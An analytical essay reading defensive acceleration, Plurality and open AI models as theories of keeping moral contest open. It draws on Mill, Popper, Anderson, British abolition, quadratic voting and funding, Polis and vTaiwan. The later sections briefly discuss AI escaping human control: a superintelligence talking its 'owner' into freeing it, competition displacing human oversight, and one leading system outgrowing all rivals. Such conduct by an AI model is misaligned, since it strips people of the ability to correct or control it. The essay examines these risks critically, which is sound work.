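# Defensive acceleration, Plurality and open AI models as theories of keeping moral contest open

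## Why moral contest matters and what would keep it open

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) usually want it to serve its users. Some of those users' moral views are probably wrong, as most people now think the views of slavery's defenders were. AI that serves its users faithfully may help them find and correct such errors, but it may also make the errors permanent by helping whoever holds power today keep it. One decentralist proposal is to give everyone capable AI so that no single set of errors can win for good.

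Three programs of the 2020s rest on some version of that answer. Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is a proposal by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, to speed up technologies that favor defense over attack and that spread power. Plurality, developed by the economist Glen Weyl, Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang and their co-authors, promotes technology that helps people cooperate across social differences while preserving those differences. The case for open models, which some AI companies make, is that releasing a model's trained parameters lets anyone run and modify it, and so keeps control of AI from being concentrated among a few organizations or people. None of these programs was intended mainly to explain how morals improve. Their proponents say a good deal about power and technology but leave unstated much of what they assume about moral change, so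 reading the programs as theories of moral contest is a reconstruction.

### AI and its users' mistakes

If the ancient Greeks had built powerful AI, they might well have given it values that people today find unethical. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses that example to argue that developers should build systems whose goals can change as ethical understanding improves, without letting the goals drift by accident.

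In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. *ProgressGym* (2024) argues that the model therefore learns the raters' blind spots along with their good judgment. The proposed remedy, "progress alignment", is to train on data from different periods so that a model learns how human values have changed. Benchmarks then test whether a model can track changing values, predict their next change and manage the feedback loop in which people and models shape each other. But history records decline as well as improvement, so someone has to decide which changes the model should learn to continue.

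A simpler and more influential target is instruction-following AI, which does what its user asks and does not pursue a moral view of its own. Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018 that AI should act on the intentions of its operators, and *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) begins its account of current alignment research with that proposal. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes a similar approach, "steerable pluralism", which treats the model as a container for each user's values. Actual products don't purely follow instructions, since their makers also train them to refuse dangerous requests. Some makers want more than obedience. Anthropic hopes for a "good, wise, and virtuous agent" in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models.

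AI with its own ethics and AI that follows instructions both affect moral change. The first gives its maker's ethics very wide influence. *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls this a "values chokepoint", meaning that the institution that trains a model fixes one baseline of values before anyone else can adapt it, and recommends spreading oversight across many legitimate centers. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite, a floor of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness for every system, with variation only above it. Even this floor could hinder moral change. In 1831, a lawfulness requirement would have barred AI from helping enslaved Jamaicans to rebel, because doing so was a crime. AI that follows instructions imposes much less, but its moral effect depends on who has it and what they want.

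### The decentralist answer and its gaps

Moral contest is open rivalry between moral views, in argument, organizing and ways of living, in which a prevailing view can lose. Entrenchment is the state in which nobody can any longer displace the present values or rulers, even if they are wrong. The closest term in the literature is value lock-in, which the EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines as a state in which nobody can any longer change the values that determine the long-term future.

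Oppressive regimes of the past weakened over time as rulers died, heirs read the founding texts differently, and officials and soldiers sometimes refused orders. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can, would remove such limits. It would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed statement of values perfectly, and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for millions of years, plausibly trillions. Whether anyone would do this is a separate question. But if the argument is even roughly right, a moral error could last far longer than any has so far.

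Spelled out, the decentralist reply runs like this:

1. People disagree about morals, so they do not all make the same mistakes.
2. Instruction-following AI makes each person or group better at arguing for, organizing around and living by its own view.
3. If nearly everyone has such AI, no group gains enough of an advantage to silence the rest.
4. While the rest can still speak and act, a mistaken view that prevails today can lose tomorrow.

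Disagreement gives little protection against an error that nearly everyone shares. In 1700 few people of influence in Britain objected to slavery, and spreading AI among them would have helped many people make the same mistake. Equal access to a tool also doesn't make people equal in power. A planter and an enslaved field worker with the same AI would still have differed in land, legal standing and weapons, and in practice the planter would have decided whether the worker had any AI at all. A view can also survive without spreading. A moral minority is a group whose moral claim most people currently reject, and the majority may ignore it for centuries without silencing it.

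So the decentralist needs some theory of how contest turns into improvement.

### How contest might improve morals

Moral progress is change for the better in moral beliefs, practices or institutions, such as the abolition of slavery. Philosophers disagree about how much the term should cover. In *Moral progress*, Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) distinguish a broad conception, which counts any morally desirable change, from various narrow ones. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell's narrow conception requires the change to come at least partly from people exercising or improving their moral powers, so a tyrant's death from cancer does not qualify, however welcome. The distinction matters for any program built on technology, because cheaper medicine or better locks may greatly improve lives without changing anyone's mind about what people owe each other.

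John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument from criticism in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people who silence an opinion assume they cannot be wrong about it. The opinion may be true, or it may be partly true and supply what the prevailing opinion lacks. Even a false opinion is useful because it makes people defend the true one, and people who never have to defend a true belief come to hold it as a prejudice, with little grasp of its grounds. Mill extended the argument to conduct, and wanted people to try different ways of living so that others could see which were worth adopting.

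John Stuart Mill thought that persecution has often crushed true opinions, and that the real advantage of truth is that people keep rediscovering it until it reappears at a more favorable time. That advantage depends on the persecutors eventually losing power, so entrenchment would remove it.

Karl Popper argued that institutions should be designed so that people can correct errors. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he proposed replacing the question of who should rule with the question of how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage. He valued democracy largely because it lets people remove a government without bloodshed. He preferred reform in small steps for the same reason, since after a limited change people can still see what went wrong and undo it.

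All of this works best if those in charge are willing to listen, and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson doubts that they are. Slaveholders in the United States heard arguments against slavery for generations, including the argument from the Golden Rule. Anderson's *Moral bias and corrective practices* (2015) concludes that such arguments largely failed, and explains that power biases moral belief, so people who profit from an arrangement mistake their interest for what is right. Her 2014 Lindley Lecture at the University of Kansas, on Britain's abolition of slavery, opens with John Newton, who captained slave ships before he wrote "Amazing Grace". *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, from the University of Bath, retells the story: Newton was deeply religious but had no scruples about the trade, and he looked back on it with horror only after an abolitionist movement had begun to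 challenge it seriously.

On Anderson's account, contention shifts moral belief across a society. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, Anderson (2013) counts litigation, protest and revolution as contention, alongside argument. A movement also has to make its new norms work in laws, workplaces and associations, and it can fail. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), which deals with the labor systems that followed slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, Anderson argues that societies are more likely to correct systematic moral bias when all the affected parties, including those who suffer the wrong, help to set up these experiments with new norms and interpret the results. This suggests that we can call abolition progress without simply assuming that present beliefs are right, because the change came through a process that tends to remove a known source of bias.

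Anderson's account may not apply widely, since it generalizes from a small number of histories, most of them about slavery. And if progress requires the victims to take part in the struggle, the outlook is poor for animals and future generations, who cannot petition or strike. That does not make Anderson wrong, but it would mean that some injustices can't be corrected in the usual way.

### The British abolition of slavery

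Twelve men founded a London society against the slave trade in May 1787. The petitions of 1788 gathered over 100,000 signatures, according to UK Parliament's *The history of petitions*, and the trade's defenders sent petitions of their own. In 1791 an abolition bill lost by 163 votes to 88. Campaigners also boycotted slave-grown sugar, and Thomas Clarkson, their leading organizer, claimed that some 300,000 families had given it up by the end of that year. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions, 185 of them from Scotland, the National Library of Scotland reports. The Act of 1807 banned the British slave trade but not slavery itself.

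Enslaved people fought for their own freedom. A revolt that began in French Saint-Domingue in 1791 led to Haiti's independence in 1804, and as many as 60,000 people joined a revolt in Jamaica at Christmas 1831. Parliament passed the Abolition Act in August 1833. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) records that the Act emancipated more than 800,000 people and granted their owners £20 million, which The Independent puts at 40 per cent of government expenditure in 1834. The freed people got no compensation, and everyone over six had to keep working unpaid as an "apprentice". Apprenticeship ended in 1838, and the government paid off the last of the compensation debt in 2015, according to The National Archives' *The 1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims*.

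Britain also enforced the ban at sea. Over about sixty years, the navy's West Africa Squadron intercepted 1,600 vessels and freed an estimated 160,000 people, according to Royal Museums Greenwich. Traders shipped far more people in the same period, an estimated 3.2 million West Africans according to The Maritime Executive's *Enforcing the Rule of Law*, which also credits late, aggressive raids into Brazilian harbors with helping to end Brazil's trade.

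This history supports the decentralist case only in part. Nobody in government planned the campaign, and it relied on cheap print, local meetings and the choices of ordinary shoppers. But the decisive measures took concentrated power: a Parliament that could override colonial assemblies, a treasury that could buy off the owners, and the strongest navy in the world. Planters dominated the colonial assemblies, which were the more local bodies. People who want to spread power have to explain where they would find that kind of force, or why they could do without it.

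The outcome was not assured either. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argued that a lasting campaign against slavery began only once in history, which he takes as a sign that abolition was contingent. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he traces the campaign's timing to circumstances that the American Revolution and its aftermath created. One success in several thousand years is weak evidence for any general theory, but it is a reason not to assume that a contest that stays open will reach the right result in reasonable time.

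### Four questions for any program

Mill, Popper, Anderson and the British case between them suggest four things to ask of any proposal for keeping moral contest open.

1. Where do new moral claims come from? A perfect survey of British opinion in 1750 would have found broad acceptance of slavery. The challenge came from Quakers, from a few evangelicals and Enlightenment writers, and from people who knew slavery at first hand, such as Olaudah Equiano, who published his autobiography in 1789. Better ways of measuring or combining existing opinion do not produce claims like theirs, though they may help such claims to travel.

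2. What protects those who make them? Mill feared the pressure of neighbors and customers as much as the law. The danger varied a great deal with the person. Mass petitions from manufacturing towns could frighten the government in the 1790s, as Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* notes, and so sometimes hurt the cause they supported. The Jamaican rebels of 1831 had no protection at all, and the colonial authorities executed hundreds of them.

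3. What makes others take them up? Mill relied on reasons and visible example, Anderson on pressure that the powerful cannot ignore. Parliament added money, and paid it to the wrong people. That is an uncomfortable precedent, because it suggests that a moral claim may advance sooner when someone compensates those who profit from the wrong.

4. What stops a winner from ending the contest? Popper's answer was institutions that allow people to remove their rulers. The British state suppressed a practice by force and left its defenders free to argue, organize and stand for Parliament, so the contest over slavery could in principle have gone on. Open rivalry carries a danger of its own, however. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson discusses the philosopher William MacAskill's argument that a predominant culture tends to entrench itself, so that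 competition between cultures can end with one that nobody can dislodge. On Hanson's reading, MacAskill therefore wants a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and to limit competition between values. A power of that strength could end the contest itself.

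## Voting rules and online deliberation before 2023

A vote or a signature records which side a person is on, but not how much that person cares or whether anyone on the other side could live with the result. Plurality grew out of attempts, mostly between 2012 and 2021, to build voting rules, funding rules and software that take both into account. Economists developed the rules in theory, while civic hackers in Taiwan tried the software on real disputes. The economists in particular hoped their rules would treat minorities better than majority voting does. But the minorities in their models are mostly people with unusual preferences, and a moral minority, whose claim most people reject, is a harder case.

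### Quadratic voting

Under one person, one vote, a majority that barely cares about a question can outvote a minority that cares about it deeply. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) presents quadratic voting as a response to this "tyranny of the majority", which Mill had warned of in *On Liberty*. Voters buy votes with credits, and v votes on the same question cost v² credits. Someone with 100 credits could cast ten votes on one question, five on each of four, or one on each of a hundred.

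Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, explain why the cost of votes should be the square of the number bought. They consider a choice between two options in which people pay for votes with money. If v votes cost v², one more vote costs about 2v, so its price rises in proportion to the number a person already has. A sensible voter keeps buying until the next vote costs as much as it is worth to her, which is the value she puts on winning multiplied by the chance that one more vote changes the result. If everyone faces the same chance, a voter who cares three times as much buys three times as many votes. The vote total is then proportional to the sum of everyone's values, so the option with the greater total value wins, a property no other cost function has.

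Suppose ninety people would each gain 1 from a proposal and ten would each lose 10. Majority rule passes it 90 to 10. Under quadratic voting, each opponent buys ten votes for every one a supporter buys, and the proposal fails 100 to 90.

Lalley and Weyl also show that voters do not all have the same chance of changing the result. When opinion leans clearly one way, most people buy so few votes that one person at the far end of the losing side, whom they call an extremist, may find it worthwhile to overturn the result alone. The probability that a group contains an extremist is roughly inversely proportional to the group's size, and Lalley and Weyl prove that the expected loss from bad decisions approaches zero as the group grows.

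"Bad" here means only that the decision fails to maximize total value as the voters see it. Strength of feeling isn't evidence that a moral view is right. Slave traders and planters in 1791 cared a great deal about abolition because they stood to lose fortunes, and they could have outbid many mildly sympathetic shoppers. Enslaved people, who cared most, had no vote. Giving every voter the same budget of credits removes the direct advantage of wealth, but votes then show only how much a voter cares about one question compared with the others on the ballot. Someone who cares desperately about every question has no more influence than someone who cares little about any of them.

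### Quadratic funding

Quadratic voting works on a list of options that somebody has already drawn up. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *Liberal Radicalism*, extended the idea to gifts, so that anyone could propose a project and see whether others would support it. (This is the same Buterin who would launch d/acc five years later.) A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts:

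F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If 100 people give 1 dollar each, the square roots of their gifts add up to 100, and the project gets the square of that sum, 10,000 dollars. If one person gives 100 dollars, the square root is 10 and the project gets 100 dollars. A government or philanthropist pays the difference, which is 9,900 dollars in the first case and nothing in the second.

Quadratic funding is meant to solve the free-rider problem. Suppose 100 people would benefit equally from a park. With ordinary donations, each person stops giving once another dollar of funding brings them less than a dollar of benefit, even though the other 99 would benefit too. Under quadratic funding, an extra dollar from one of 100 equal donors raises the park's funding by about 100 dollars, so she keeps giving until another dollar of funding is worth only one cent to her. At that point, another dollar of funding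 is worth one dollar to the 100 people together, which equals its cost, and economists regard that level of funding as efficient.

For this result, Buterin and his co-authors make the large assumptions that the organizers can identify every participant, that some other arrangement has already shared out resources fairly, and that donors ignore the taxes that fund the match. They accept that no sponsor has unlimited money, so in a budgeted version the sponsor pays only a fraction α of the full match. Every project is then underfunded by about the same factor, so the money is still divided in roughly the right proportions.

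### Neutral between which groups?

*Liberal Radicalism: Formal Rules for a Society Neutral among Communities* offers quadratic funding as an answer to an old dispute in political philosophy. Liberals want the state to stay neutral between ways of living. Their communitarian critics reply that a neutral state cannot sustain the communities that make many ways of living possible. According to the 2018 paper, the critics are partly right about both private giving and majority voting. Private giving underfunds every shared project, and the shortfall grows with the number of people a project serves. Majority voting follows the middle voter and may give nothing to a project that only a small community values. Quadratic funding supports groups of any size without an official who decides which groups deserve it.

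The authors also wanted groups to be able to form, merge and dissolve. They point to Lebanon, where the constitution divides power among religious communities. They think such arrangements have kept the peace surprisingly well but have also fixed old divisions in law. *A Crossroads, Not an Island* (Hitzig and Weyl 2020) bases this on the view that an individual is a crossroads of many communities and is free because the combination is unique. RadicalxChange (2019), which Weyl founded to promote such rules, likewise complains in a statement of its aims that democratic states easily become rigid and oppress minorities.

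It is less clear that this kind of neutrality helps a moral minority. Quadratic funding ignores what a group believes but favors groups with more members, and a moral claim usually starts with few supporters. If each of the twelve founders of the London society against the slave trade had given a pound in 1787, they would have raised 12 pounds by ordinary giving and 144 under quadratic funding. A thousand defenders of the trade, each giving a pound, would have raised 1,000 pounds by ordinary giving and 1,000,000 under quadratic funding. The defenders' lead would have grown from about 83 to 1 to almost 7,000 to 1.

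A few years later, quadratic funding would have suited the abolitionists well. By then they had a mass following of modest means, and many of their most determined opponents were rich merchants and planters. A hundred shoppers who gave a pound each would have raised as much for their cause as a planter who gave £10,000 would have raised for his. So quadratic funding probably gives a popular cause valuable help against concentrated wealth, but does much less for a cause that is not yet popular. It would not have directly helped enslaved people, who had little money to give and whom the authorities would not have registered as participants.

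Buterin and his co-authors also consider letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, since what one group considers a public good may harm another. They give hate speech as an example. Such payments would also let citizens act against fraud, but they would be dangerous for a moral minority. If 100 people gave a dollar each to an unpopular cause, it would receive 10,000 dollars, but if 100 others each paid a dollar against it, the square roots would cancel and it would receive nothing. Buterin and his co-authors mention free speech as a reason for caution and leave the matter open.

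### Fake identities, collusion and Gitcoin

Quadratic funding pays much more for many small gifts than for one large gift of the same total, so a donor can profit by posing as many people. Suppose α = 0.1 and a fraudster registers as 20 people, giving x dollars under each name. Buterin and his co-authors calculate that she pays 20x and her project, which may be her own bank account, receives 0.1 × (20√x)² = 40x. She doubles her money and can repeat the fraud. They say the system "simply cannot get off the ground" if organizers cannot prevent this.

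Real people can collude as well. A hundred conspirators who each put in 1,000 dollars would receive a million in total, or 10,000 each, for a profit of 9,000 each. But each of them has a reason to cheat. A member who secretly gives nothing still collects 9,801 dollars, which is 801 more than the profit she would have made by keeping her word. The paper concludes that a cartel will tend to fall apart unless its members can watch and punish each other.

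Close communities can do that. Buterin and his co-authors acknowledge the paradox that a rule meant to foster community works as designed only where strong ties do not already exist. They recommend verifying identities and auditing small groups whose large gifts attract large matches. These safeguards raise a further difficulty for moral minorities. Members of a persecuted sect or an early abolition society may trust each other and give generously, so their group could easily fit that description, and they may have good reasons to keep their names off any list.

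The best-known practical test of quadratic funding took place on Gitcoin, a platform that raises money for open-source software. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, examined Gitcoin's early rounds and found that the matching money ran out early in each. Donors tended to spread small amounts over many projects, which used up the pool faster. Pasquini also found significant reciprocal backing, in which projects' supporters fund each other. They may be trading favors strategically, or they may just like each other's work, since the field is small.

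The shortage of money follows from the formula. If ten projects each attracted 1,000 one-dollar gifts, they would be entitled to a total of 10 million dollars. A sponsor with a pool of 250,000 dollars could cover about 2.5 percent of the match. *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022) analyzes a variant that pays out only the sponsor's pool and holds back the donors' own gifts, perhaps for later rounds. The 2018 proof describes a society that pays for every good worth having, but in a real round with a fixed pool, projects compete for shares, and one project's success leaves less for the others.

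This explains the common complaint that such rounds are popularity contests. A supporter who raises her gift from 1 dollar to 4 adds 1 to the sum of square roots, and so does a new donor who gives 1 dollar. A project can therefore gain more by becoming known to many casual donors than by mattering a great deal to a few. In defense of the rule, any system that relies on many people's judgment will reward publicity to some extent, and ordinary charity rewards both publicity and the favor of the rich. But the scattered gifts that Pasquini found suggest that many donors did not weigh each project very carefully.

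### How Polis looks for agreement

Funding rules measure support but do little to change anyone's mind. Polis, an open-source system for large online discussions, is designed to show people where they agree. According to Participedia, the designers of Polis were responding to the Iranian protests of 2009 and 2010 and to Occupy Wall Street, and they released the code in 2016 after requests from Taiwan's government.

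1. Participants write short statements, each containing one idea, that others can judge alone.
2. Other participants see these statements one at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply, so there is no thread in which to start a fight.
3. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement.
4. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most. This reduces a table with perhaps hundreds of columns to a flat map on which each person is a point.
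5. A clustering method, K-means, divides the points into a few opinion groups of people who voted alike.
6. Polis displays the map while the discussion is still going on. It picks out statements that distinguish each group from the rest, and others that win support in all of them.

Polis looks for statements with support in every group by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees, with a small correction for groups in which few people have voted. If there is one group of 900 people and another of 100, a statement that 95 percent of the large group and 10 percent of the small one agree with has 86.5 percent support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. A statement with 70 percent support in each group has less support overall but scores 0.49. This is an early example of bridging, or ranking statements by the support they get from people who usually disagree. The social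 network X later adopted a related method for its Community Notes.

A small group can thus keep a statement it dislikes from appearing as common ground, whatever the majority thinks, but it has no matching power to promote its own claims. If 95 percent of the small group and 5 percent of the large one want to abolish slavery, a statement calling for abolition scores less than 0.05. Polis may still show the statement as typical of the small group, so other participants can see it. This depends on the software identifying the small group as a separate cluster. A handful of dissenters may contribute too little to the overall variation to form one, and the software would then place them in a larger group.

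Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) report in *Polis* that the system has built shared understanding, discouraged trolling and directly affected legislation. They helped make the system, so their assessment is not independent. The legislation they mean includes some in Taiwan, where the dispute over Uber made Polis famous.

### vTaiwan and Uber

In 2012, a group of Taiwanese citizens who found the government's economic plans opaque built websites that presented official information more clearly. They called their network g0v, and readers could reach a shadow site by changing "gov" to "g0v" in the address. According to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*, the network later launched vTaiwan, a process for public participation in rule-making, and ran a four-week survey on Uber in the summer of 2015. Tang, then a civic hacker, was a leading participant.

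vTaiwan's UberX discussion was about whether drivers who carried passengers in private cars should obey the same laws as taxi and rental companies. The opening page, *UberX 自用車載客*, told people to begin with "I feel", put separate feelings in separate statements and avoid questions. It explained that the discussion was meant to find the variety of groups and the opinions they shared, so the map did not show how many people held a view. The organizers would then ask the transport ministry to respond.

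Nishio excerpts Tang's account in *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*. Four opinion groups merged into two within a few days. One, with about 45 percent of the participants, gathered around a demand that the authorities cancel the registration of Uber's Taiwanese company, and the other held very different views. On August 27 the organizers held a public meeting for people from the online debate. In the transcript on archive.tw (2015), the chair welcomes participants who had previously exchanged remarks only online and asks them to share the microphones.

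The government then created a class of "multi-purpose" taxis that passengers could book by app. Uber could have operated legally under this system if it had accepted taxi rules, but it did not. *Uber's Taiwan Trauma* (2017), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, reports that in December 2016 the legislature raised the fines on Uber drivers to the highest in the world and invited passengers to report drivers. The following month, Uber made a deal with a taxi drivers' union in Taipei to hire taxi drivers, while still asking for its own rules.

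Uber later worked through rental-car companies, and the dispute reopened in February 2019, when the transport ministry proposed to tighten the rental rules. Uber's *Service Continues* says that its business involved 10,000 drivers, more than 200 rental firms and 3 million customers, and complains that the consultation excluded all of them. Uber's *A Failure In Due Process* objects that the multi-purpose taxi rules allowed neither flexible prices nor flexible work. Uber had an obvious interest in making these objections, but an editorial in the Taipei Times (2019) also called the proposal crude and said that its unstated purpose was to exclude Uber and protect the established taxi fleets. A comparison by Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat (2020) lists Taiwan among the places that made special rules to keep Uber from competing directly with taxis.

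Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2019) interviewed drivers who had worked through three phases of regulation. The drivers felt that the rules made their work legitimate, but the rules also limited their access to the platforms and changed the nature of the job.

The Polis discussion contributed to a legal compromise that did not settle the conflict. The taxi fleets lost nothing by taking part in 2015 and could still lobby legislators and the ministry afterwards. Four years later, the ministry handled much the same question through an ordinary 60-day consultation.

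That choice also helps to explain why vTaiwan's use declined after its first years. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, says that staff from the relevant agencies had to take part in vTaiwan and were specially trained as "participation officers". A duty to take part is much weaker than a duty to adopt the result, and ministries kept their older procedures. vTaiwan had also concentrated on issues involving the internet, such as online sales of regulated goods, where ordinary law-making had stalled, and there was a limited number of these. The project also became more dependent on official support. Volunteers started it, but Tang entered the government in 2016, and the Computational Democracy Project describes vTaiwan as run by the government's digital innovation office. Because ministers could stop using the process whenever they liked, it offered little protection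 to people they would prefer not to hear.

### "How AI Fails Us"

Until this point Weyl and his collaborators had written mostly about democracy and markets. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) applied the same thinking to AI. Its seven authors included Weyl, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political theorist Danielle Allen. The paper quotes lines in which Tang answers the slogan "the singularity is near" with "the Plurality is here".

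The paper criticizes what it calls "actually existing AI", the program that OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory were pursuing at the time. Its authors argue that these companies measured progress by how well a machine matched or beat humans without human help. By that measure, a success is more impressive when it takes fewer people and more computing power. They conclude that pursuing autonomy leads to centralization, even if nobody intends it. They cite Microsoft's investment of 1 billion dollars in OpenAI, where a staff of about 150 directed the money. By their estimate, the ratio of money to people was roughly the same as at the Soviet state planning agency in 1975.

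They also make an economic case. Automation takes tasks away from workers, while other inventions create new tasks for them, and between 1947 and 1987 the two effects roughly balanced in the United States. After that, automation removed tasks faster than other inventions created them. They cite an estimate by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that automation accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the rise in wage inequality. They add that aiming to automate whatever work is now economically valuable treats present ideas of value as fixed, when those ideas have always changed along with technology. This is close to the worry about entrenchment, but their subject is the economy and they don't develop the point into a theory of moral change.

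Soviet planners failed largely because they could not know enough about local conditions, and Siddarth and colleagues expect centralized AI to fail in a similar way by optimizing crude measures. They also fear that it will concentrate power and spread the values of a narrow group of engineers. These concerns are in tension, because centralized AI as incompetent as the planners would be wasteful and harmful, but its rulers would probably struggle to hold power forever. The danger to moral contest is much greater if centralized AI is competent, and in that case the Soviet precedent offers no reassurance. AI systems have since become far more general and autonomous than those of 2021, which makes Siddarth and colleagues' doubts about general intelligence look weaker and their fear of concentrated power more pressing.

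Instead of a single rival goal, the paper proposes many kinds of technology that complement people, let them help set goals and build on one another. It cites Taiwan's digital democracy and Wikipedia as successes, and expresses hope for a future of "proliferating difference, agonism, and, hopefully, cooperation across that difference". Agonism means conflict between opponents who accept each other's right to go on opposing them, so this is closer to moral contest than anything in the proofs about voting and funding. The paper's one limit is that all these goals must stay within a framework of human rights, which would rule out a revival of slavery however many people wanted it. The limit would also give special status to present beliefs about who has rights. People who think the framework leaves someone out, as campaigners for animals do, would first have to get it changed.

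## Defensive acceleration as first stated in 2023

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which called for more technology, more markets and less fear of either. A month later the board of OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, without much explanation, then took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. People who worked on AI were already arguing about whether to speed it up or slow it down. At the end of November Vitalik Buterin tried to answer both sides in a 10,000-word essay, *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) presented as a response to Andreessen. Buterin (2023) agreed that technology has improved life enormously and that delaying it does harm. But he argued that its direction matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone won't lead it in the right direction.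 He thought OpenAI's board showed what happens when a few unaccountable people hold great power and act on secret information. The essay appealed to people who agreed on little else. Interviewing Buterin for 80,000 Hours in 2024, Rob Wiblin said it might be the only thing that both Andreessen and a well-known social media account warning of human extinction had shared with approval.

### What the d stands for

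The name d/acc is a variation on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement to advance technology as fast as possible. In *My techno-optimism* the d stands for four words. "Defensive" technologies make it easier to protect people than to attack them. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies relative to others, which effective altruists had already discussed as differential technology development. "Decentralized" means that protection should not depend on a central operator whom everyone has to trust. "Democratic" covers tools that help groups make decisions, such as Polis, though Buterin admits that calling these tools defense is a stretch.

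He sorts defense into four areas:

- Physical defense includes missile shields, but Buterin cares more about infrastructure that keeps working in a crisis. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected after Russia invaded.
- Biological defense includes filtering indoor air, so that fewer people catch a new virus before anyone has a vaccine.
- Cyber defense deals with attacks in which everyone can agree who the attacker is. With a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, a person can show that she is a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen.
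- Information defense deals with cases in which people disagree about who the attacker is. Buterin's favorite example is Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on X when people from across the political spectrum approve of them.

Zero-knowledge proofs could ease the conflict in quadratic funding between verifying donors and protecting persecuted groups. In principle such a group could prove that it has 500 separate members and name none of them. (This hides their names, but it doesn't help a member whose neighbors watch her walk to the meeting.)

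Information defense is more of a problem for a moral minority because people disagree about what counts as an attack. Everyone would call a thief who empties someone's account an attacker, but Jamaican planters also saw abolitionist pamphlets as attacks. Nielsen (2023) remarks in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that today's misinformation may be tomorrow's conventional wisdom. Buterin sees the danger of letting an authority decide what is true, so he prefers tools that look for agreement between opponents. Such a tool can't easily silence an unpopular claim (Community Notes, for example, leaves the original post in place), but it won't do much to promote the claim either.

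### AI as a tool

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he put the probability of an outcome as bad as extinction from AI at 8 or 9 percent, slightly lower than his estimate a year earlier. He also worries about what would happen if people survived. He asked around for a fictional future with superintelligent AI that people would want to live in, and the most common answer by far was Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live long and comfortable lives while AI systems called Minds run everything. Buterin sees those humans as pets. They could presumably still argue about right and wrong, but their arguments would affect how things are run only if the Minds chose to listen.

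He doesn't expect superintelligent AI to stay obedient, either. He asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and suspects that most could talk the child into signing a paper that set them free. Competition would make the problem worse, because groups that let AI make their decisions would outperform groups that insisted on human control.

Buterin uses the term "polytheistic AI" for the idea that many rival AI systems would keep each other in check. This is close to the basic decentralist answer, and he has sympathy for it but doubts that it is stable. Ethereum's developers tried to stop any one program from running most of the network, and the leading program's share fell from over 70 percent to under 45, but only because people kept working at it. In the 80,000 Hours interview he adds that if every AI improves at the same exponential rate, the ratio between the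 leader and the others stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, even a small lead grows in proportion. Suppose that each system's rate of improvement is proportional to the square of its present ability. By the time a follower that started at 9 had reached 90, a leader that started at 10 would have grown without limit. Real systems would hit physical limits first, but possibly not soon enough to help the follower.

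The usual alternative is to put the most powerful AI under a single international body. Buterin ran nine polls asking whether people would rather delay advanced AI by ten years for everyone or give one organization a ten-year monopoly on it, and a majority chose delay in every poll. As Nielsen points out, people who follow the co-founder of a cryptocurrency network are unusually likely to dislike central control, so the polls are weak evidence of what everyone else thinks.

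The remaining option is AI that extends its user. In today's image generators, a person types a request and the AI does the rest. Buterin would prefer something more like Photoshop, in which the artist and the AI take turns revising a draft. He says that getting a specific picture he wants can take twenty rounds. He hopes developers will tighten this loop over time, first with better screens and sensors, then with brain-computer interfaces, and perhaps eventually by uploading human minds to computers. The user would apply her own judgment, including her moral judgment, at every step.

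Wiblin objected that nobody who wanted to fly from New York to London as fast as possible would build the aircraft around a bird. Buterin replied that flight is an easy goal to specify, whereas human intelligence evolved largely to handle other people, and AI learns from text and video that humans made. But he conceded that competition might eventually eliminate the human part. This seems to be a serious weakness in his alternative, since he rejects obedient superintelligence partly because competition would undermine it.

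Nielsen, a physicist who writes about technology and society, doubts that ordinary users would have much control even if AI systems remained tools. His browser is open source, so in principle he can change it, but in practice he takes what its makers give him. AI that writes code has since made such changes much easier, but users still have to know what they want and describe it well, which Nielsen thinks takes real skill.

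### From easy defense to liberty

Buterin mostly makes his political argument through examples. Its premises seem to be these:

1. Some technologies make attack cheaper and others make protection cheaper, and people can choose to develop the second kind faster.
2. Where protection is cheap, a small group can refuse outsiders' demands and live by its own rules.
3. Where attack is cheap, people either suffer constant conflict or accept a protector who is strong enough to stop it.
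4. A protector that strong is hard to remove.
5. AI may abolish the practical limits that have stopped past rulers from controlling everyone.
6. So people who want liberty to last should speed up forms of protection that small groups can run for themselves.

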